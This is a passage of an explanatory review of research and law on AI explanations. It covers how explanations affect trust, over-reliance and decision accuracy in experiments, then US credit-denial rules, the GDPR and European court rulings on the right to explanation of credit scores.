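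Who made a tool, and why, can matter more to trust than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated the figures, but the account made little difference to their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. In Lee and See's terms, the residents based their trust on the tool's purpose, while the explanation covered its process.

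### Clinicians

Clinicians can compare an explanation with more professional knowledge than most participants have. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies, could increase or decrease it in two, and had no clear effect in the other three.

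The evidence that explanations increase trust is weaker than the number of positive studies suggests. The largest of the five positive studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who thought an AI's results were more explainable were more inclined to trust it, which is a correlation between two opinions. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people are not always good at judging what changed their minds. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

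Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays along with diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the X-rays that explained the advice. The marks had little or no effect on how much the physicians trusted the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnoses.

Two studies by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues help explain how explanations can lower trust or fail to change it. In the first, physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs often skipped explanations that seemed slow, complicated or redundant. Some read explanations only to confirm what they already thought. In the second, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation if it came with an explanation, but several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand. A longer explanation may therefore lower a busy doctor's trust even if it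 describes the system more accurately.

Trust increased in half of the ten studies, but none of them assessed how much trust was warranted. A hospital would need to know that to judge whether the increase was desirable.

### Trust and checking

In the fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the model more said they used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the documents less often (r = −0.29). By the calculation above, trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of documents. These effects are small but worrying, because the model was wrong about half of the claims. Its explanations always supported its verdict, so anyone who relied on them alone could easily have missed a mistake.

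The correlations do not show that reading explanations made people trust the model or stop checking, because trust may have come first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Warren and colleagues also assigned people to groups at random, and those who received real explanations were much less likely to open every document. This is better evidence that explanations reduce checking. Opening fewer documents could be a reasonable way to save time if the explanation summarises them accurately.

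Warren and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the model's advice, but negative correlations within all three groups. Average trust hardly differed between the groups, so these numbers cannot all be right, and one set is probably a reporting error.

### Losing in court

A person who loses a court case has a strong reason to doubt the decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, an explanation of how it reached its recommendation, or no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

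| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

An increase of 1.40 points in confidence is large for an experiment of this kind, but it left people only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and on average they were still inclined to appeal. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of explanations. People expect a court to give reasons, so the group without an explanation may have been reacting to an unusually bad way of announcing a decision.

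The Dublin researchers think explanations raise trust by making people feel the process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. The earlier paper *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. Making the AI's decisions easier to interpret reduced the gap, as did giving people a hearing. If explanations raise trust mainly by making people feel respected, a court could get some of the same increase by listening to people, even if it told them nothing more about the AI.

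### Questionnaires, short tasks and low stakes

Most participants in these experiments risked nothing by trusting the system. In the Dublin study, for example, the ruling was imagined, so no participant faced prison or the loss of a home because of it. Langer's photocopier experiment suggests that people may behave differently when more is at stake, since the empty reason stopped working when the request was larger. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people fared when AI had helped to handle or decide their case in the UK justice system.

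*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes two experiments on software that predicts crime. In the first, which involved retired police officers, participants reported more trust when explanations combined text with visuals than with other types of explanation. But no type of explanation in either experiment made people better at trusting the system only when they should.

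Explanations sometimes have little effect on how often people agree with an AI or how confident they feel. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's advice, with and without explanations about fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their confidence in their own decisions did not change significantly. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

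Short sessions are another limitation. Participants in the fact-checking experiment took about 30 minutes on average. A nurse who uses a warning system every day learns how often its alarms are false, and that experience may soon outweigh any first impression from an explanation. Early experiments on expert systems had a similar problem. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues point out in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that most used simulated systems, which generally gave explanations only after the recommendation.

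The design of a task can also force people to pay attention to explanations. In trial sessions for the fact-checking study, participants had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. These changes were sensible for studying explanations, but the experiment cannot show how often people would read explanations if left to themselves.

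### Is more trust a good result?

An explanation does not usually change the system it describes. If a lender's model is right 80% of the time, it is still right 80% of the time after the lender attaches reasons to each decision. So an increase in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before.

Explanations sometimes raise trust in experiments. In one case, people avoided the better joke-recommending program because they found it opaque. An explanation that persuaded them to use it would have given them better jokes without changing the program. A hospital might face the same problem if doctors ignore a diagnostic tool that does well in tests. But the hospital needs those test results to know that the doctors trust the tool too little, and it could show them the results instead of an explanation. This would also be safer, because doctors who trust a tool for its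 results have a reason to reconsider if the results get worse.

The court study shows why the average level of trust is not enough to judge an explanation. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. The figures below are hypothetical:

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Total appeals | Wrong rulings nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
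| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 40 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone | 45 | 405 | 450 | 55 |
| An explanation that helps people recognise errors | 90 | 360 | 450 | 10 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals by a quarter. But the reassuring explanation raises the number of wrong rulings that go unchallenged from 40 to 55, while the informative one lowers it to 10. Measuring only how many people intended to appeal would not reveal this difference. The Dublin researchers' results, as ResponseSource reports them, do not separate correct rulings from incorrect ones, so a court should not treat the lower intention to appeal as evidence that its explanations are good.

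People may value feeling respected even if it does not help them notice mistakes. But a court can respect people and still give them the information they need to appeal, so it does not have to choose a reassuring explanation over an informative one.

Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. This distinction is easier to apply to a designer's intentions than to an experiment's results, because both approaches can raise trust. Researchers could test for the difference using Jacovi and colleagues' proposal to change the quality of the model. They could build a good and a bad version, then randomly assign people to use one of them with or without explanations. A useful explanation would widen the gap in trust between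 the versions, by raising trust in the good one or lowering it in the bad one, while a merely persuasive explanation would raise trust equally in both.

Davis and colleagues think researchers should mostly stop measuring trust. They say that designing explanations to maximise trust is like gaming a metric, and think that trust should grow as people use a reliable system and benefit from it. They want researchers to give people a task instead, such as finding out why a model made a mistake, and compare those who have an explanation with those who don't. They would measure trust only in long-term studies of whole systems in real use.

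This is good advice for studying loan officers, who may use the same model for years and see which of the loans they approved go unpaid. It is harder to apply to refused applicants, who may deal with the model only once and never find out whether it was right, so they cannot build trust through long experience. Researchers could still test whether an explanation helps applicants tell a wrong refusal from a correct one, as the FCA did with its five credit decisions.

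## Whether explanations improve decisions in experiments

Researchers can measure whether explanations improve decisions by giving participants cases with known answers and counting how many they get right. Participants might diagnose patients whose illness was later confirmed by tests, or predict which former students dropped out of university.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

In the standard design, some people decide alone, some see an AI's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. Researchers have to compare the second group with the third to find out what the explanation adds, because comparing the first with the third shows only the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

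The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was small enough to be due to chance, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the map's effect.

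The test cases also have to include some that the AI gets wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. In such an experiment, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often improves their score.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. The person follows 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. An explanation then raises these rates to 95% and 75%:

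| | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| **Total right** | **80** | **81** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The person's accuracy rises by one point, but they catch 5 of the AI's mistakes instead of 8. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice the AI's mistakes would be less safe in that respect, and the average accuracy would not show this.

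If the AI is right in a share q of cases, and the person follows a share r of its correct advice and w of its wrong advice, the share of right decisions is:

q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

The result therefore depends partly on q, which researchers often set by choosing the cases. If the AI in the example were right on only 60 cases, the same change in behaviour would lower the person's score from 70 to 67.

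Whether an explanation improves decisions also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the original example, the explanation prevents four rejections of correct advice and causes three acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the total harm rises from 8 + 24 = 32 units to 4 + 30 = 34.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier experiments reporting a benefit from explanations had generally used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI that was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation could have improved their scores just by making them follow the AI more often, and they would have done better still by always following it.

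### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest remedy is to report results separately for correct and wrong advice. In the 100-case example, over-reliance rises from 60% to 75%, while under-reliance (the share of correct advice that the person rejects) falls from 10% to 5%.

These rates do not show whether the advice influenced anyone. A person who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-relying on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 studies, describes two newer measures that deal with this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice:

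- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share in which the person changes to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% both on following the AI's correct advice and on rejecting its wrong advice. A person who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

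In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict from university records whether each of 15 students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. They switched 48% of the time when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

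Some participants also saw which facts had influenced the AI, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description. The charts and descriptions made people more likely to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written description switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The descriptions were persuasive but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. This evidence is exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues had planned the study to answer other questions.

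Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice may itself change how they respond to that advice, because they have already thought about the case. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this procedure at least some of the time. Their results may therefore understate over-reliance in workplaces where people see the AI's advice first.

### The pooled results

A meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg covers both of the main comparisons. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks with right and wrong answers. The effect in each row is the difference between the groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation:

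| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with no support about 64% of the time, but would outscore someone with unexplained advice only about 53% of the time.

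Even the small added gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example because the researchers didn't report how they assigned people to groups, or because they excluded participants afterwards. The added gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it could be zero.

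In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues also estimated the added effect at 0.07, but with only 999 observations they could not distinguish it from zero. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so an organisation cannot assume that its own explanations will have the average effect.

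The type of explanation does not account for much of this variation. In Haag's analysis, the added effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Haag's results are good evidence that the kinds of explanations tested have added little to average accuracy. They cannot show whether explanations made people safer or less safe when the AI was wrong, because the analysis combined correct and wrong advice into one score. It also left out other possible benefits, such as faster decisions or learning that helps with later cases.

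### When the advice is wrong

Bansal and colleagues separated the two kinds of advice in an experiment with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so participants could not do well just by following its advice.

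Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that an expert had picked out. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so they and the AI corrected some of each other's mistakes. Those who also saw highlighting for the AI's chosen answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

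On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised their accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and may have learned to rely on it less.

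Researchers also tested an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and reasons for both answers when it was not. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

Professionals also have trouble with wrong advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the US to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. Some of the AI models advising them were deliberately biased. One gave pneumonia a high probability whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray, so a clinician could in principle notice that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

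| | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and even that could be due to chance. Unlike the highlighting in the beer reviews, the heatmaps did not make matters worse. But this was an important test of the common argument that experts will use explanations to notice when a model is relying on the wrong thing, and the clinicians mostly did not.

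### More confidence without more accuracy

An explanation can also make people surer of an answer without making the answer better. In the first of three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time:

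| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate but not more confident after seeing the AI's answer, and more confident but not more accurate after seeing the explanation. The increase in confidence was small, and the explanation may not have caused all of it. Participants always saw the explanation last, and a third look at a puzzle might by itself make people more confident. They had also already committed to an answer twice, which may have made them less willing to change it.

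The second experiment avoided these problems by randomly assigning 100 students to five groups, each with a different kind of support. Students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. The differences among those four groups could easily be due to chance. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from explanations.

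Loan officers who are unsure about a refusal might ask a colleague or check the applicant's file. They are less likely to do either if they have become more confident without good reason.

### Making people think first

People often pay little attention to explanations. In the experiment on university students, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it.

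The AI had agreed with these participants' first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This saves time, but people are least likely to pay attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs intended to make people think before accepting advice. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and what to use instead, and estimated how much the change would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar the flavour would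 be. In a quarter of the test cases, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made others:

- click a button to see the suggestion;
- give their own answer first, then decide whether to change it; or
- wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image.

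The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Explained advice with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance on this choice from 64% to 48%. The overall average did not improve, which implies that people made less use of correct advice. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, accuracy when it was right must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse than those without AI on the cases the AI got wrong.

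Every group that saw advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop from 49% to 8% was due to each. It is better evidence that the way a system presents its advice can matter even when the explanation stays the same.

The forcing designs also had drawbacks. Participants found them more complex, and people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred might therefore pick a less safe one. A 30-second wait per application would add 100 minutes to the day of a loan officer who reviews 200 applications.

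Forcing designs also helped some participants more than others. Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped both those who enjoyed it and those who did not to choose the right ingredient to replace. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best substitute. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%.

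### When an error is cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of getting the right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the AI's advice without checking. This could account for many of the disappointing results in earlier experiments.

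Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, and highlighted a path through the maze as its explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following the path instead of solving the maze.

In small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

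They then changed how hard the explanation was to check. One version described the path in words, such as "left, left, up", so people had to trace each step themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from advice alone. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people readily reject wrong advice when the mistake is obvious.

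A higher bonus also reduced over-reliance. In the fourth study, 114 people received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of the mazes, a person can gain at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze on average by checking with the higher bonus, and 0.2 cents with the lower one. People therefore have less to gain from checking as an AI becomes more accurate. Many workplaces also give staff little personal reason to check. If a loan officer accepts a wrong refusal, for example, the applicant bears most of the harm.

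The maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Highlighted words in a beer review prove much less, because a reader still has to check the rest of the review for contrary opinions.

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment suggests that explanations can sometimes help without offering such a clear proof. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong:

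| | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the AI's explanations, they accepted more of its correct answers and fixed more of its mistakes. They outscored the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Supporters of explanations hope for this pattern, but people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

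It is unclear why these explanations worked so well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. That could help account for the difference between the LSAT and the picture puzzles, but the experts' explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were also written and helped much less. In that experiment, a researcher had written supporting arguments even for wrong answers. The AI's own arguments for its wrong answers may have had flaws that were easier to spot than the researcher's, but neither experiment tested this.

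The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each group had only 20 people, all students in technical subjects. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

The effort of checking also helps explain the results of the FCA's credit experiment, in which disclosure helped slightly with wrong entries in the applicant's data but not with flawed rules. A person can check an entry quickly by comparing it with the application. To check whether a rule was sensible, participants would have needed different information, such as how often people with similar incomes and debts had repaid their loans.

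## What laws and courts require

Many organisations explain their decisions because the law requires it, whether or not the explanations help anyone notice a mistake. Some of these laws are much older than the experiments that test this. US lawmakers hoped that explanations would discourage discrimination, while European lawmakers wanted a human to remain responsible for decisions that change people's lives.

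### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Two years later it extended the ban to race, age and other characteristics, and gave refused applicants a right to know why. Lawmakers expected that lenders would find it harder to discriminate if they had to state their reasons. They also thought applicants could use those reasons to improve their chances and correct wrong information.

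Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must be specific, so a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find it puzzling. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

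In explainable AI terms, these rules require a short, faithful feature attribution, but not a justification or a counterfactual. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly, or why that should matter.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Here is a hypothetical scorecard with three factors:

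| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 (15 more) | 50 (30 more) |
| Existing debt | 15 | 40 (25 more) | 40 (25 more) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 (5 more) | 30 (20 more) |

This applicant fell short mainly on debt when compared with people who barely passed, but mainly on income when compared with all applicants. Both statements are true, and the lender may use either method. An applicant who wants to pass next time would learn more from the first comparison.

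A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so a clerk can find the reasons for a credit denial by subtraction. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so this method does not work. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

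A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the checklist of sample reasons that many lenders copy into their notices. Lenders could not tick the closest item if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network still must give specific reasons for refusing credit. But lenders no longer have the regulator's official view on when a post-hoc approximation is accurate enough.

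Automated credit scoring became standard in the US while lenders were legally required to give reasons for denying credit, so that requirement evidently did not make it impractical. Most of that experience comes from simple scorecards, though, so it is weaker evidence about complex models.

### The argument over the European wording

European law first restricted automated decisions rather than requiring explanations of them. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess someone's behaviour, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). An EU directive of 1995 generalised the idea, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept it in Article 22.

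Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score, because EU data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token review. It can be hard to tell whether a review meets this standard, as with the Dutch civil servants who reviewed childcare claims without knowing why the model had picked them.

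Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to disclose that they use automated decision-making, state its significance and likely consequences, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

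In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed the following year. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting such a right in the binding text but left it out. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording as Article 15 but apply when an organisation collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the wording could refer only to how a system works in general. On this reading, a lender would have to tell applicants that its model considers income and debt, but not why it refused any one of them.

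Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the recipient, for example in contesting a decision. People can also make a request under Article 15 after a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full account of how it works, together with the applicant's data, already explains the refusal.

Wachter and colleagues relied mainly on the drafting history and the wording, while Selbst and Powles relied more on the purpose of the right. The dispute remained largely theoretical until people who could not get credit or a phone contract went to court.

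### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells banks and shops a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay what they owe. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used the data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It would not disclose how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan.

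On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. The lender that refused the applicant did not know how SCHUFA, the credit agency, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision.

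National courts still had to decide in each case whether the recipient had relied strongly on the score. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an appeal court in Nuremberg held that possible influence is not enough, and that a score the recipient uses as only one criterion among several is not itself a decision. This created a practical problem for applicants, who would need evidence from inside the bank to show how much the score had mattered.

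### How much an organisation must explain

In the next major case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which declined to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrecy. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information Dun & Bradstreet did disclose suggested that the customer's creditworthiness was very good. If so, the explanation was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

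The Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result, which settled much of the earlier dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach that result, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account written afterwards by a language model would not meet this requirement unless someone had checked it against the process that produced the score.

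The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that an organisation might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The earlier loan applicant, who earned £22,000 and owed £9,000, shows how the standard might apply. Telling the applicant "We consider income and debt" would explain too little, because it does not show how the lender used those figures. A file containing the model's weights would be complete but useless to the applicant. "With an income of £34,000, you would have been approved" is much closer to the Court's suggestion. However, the Court did not specify which changes to report, so an organisation could still select a harmless counterfactual and omit a more embarrassing one, as in Huang and Grote's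 example of the rejected job applicant.

Trade secrets do not give organisations a general exemption from disclosure. A company that objects must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the company must disclose. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

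A procedure like this could have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose COMPAS questionnaire contained a mistake. A judge with access to the program could have checked how much the mistake affected his score without publishing the weights.

### Germany's SCHUFA rulings of 2026

Four people tested these principles against SCHUFA in the German courts. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter listing the data it held on them and the scores it had passed to businesses in the previous year. The letters also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these ratings and how much each one counted. An appeal court in Dresden ruled largely in their favour in October 2025.

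The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set those judgments aside on 21 October 2026. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that Dresden would have to hear all four cases again. SCHUFA had formally won, but the written reasons were less favourable to it. Rijo writes in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026) that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other, and cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret.

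The judges also made it easier to show that a score was decisive. They named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If SCHUFA sends a score and the business turns the person down immediately afterwards, courts can now presume that the score was the reason. Lawyers call this a factual presumption, and Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares it to seeing lightning and then hearing thunder. Applicants no longer need the business's internal records to begin making their case.

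The right is narrower for people who have not lost anything. Someone who is just curious about their score, or wants to check it before applying for a flat, cannot demand the weights. The judges also doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers, not for lenders.

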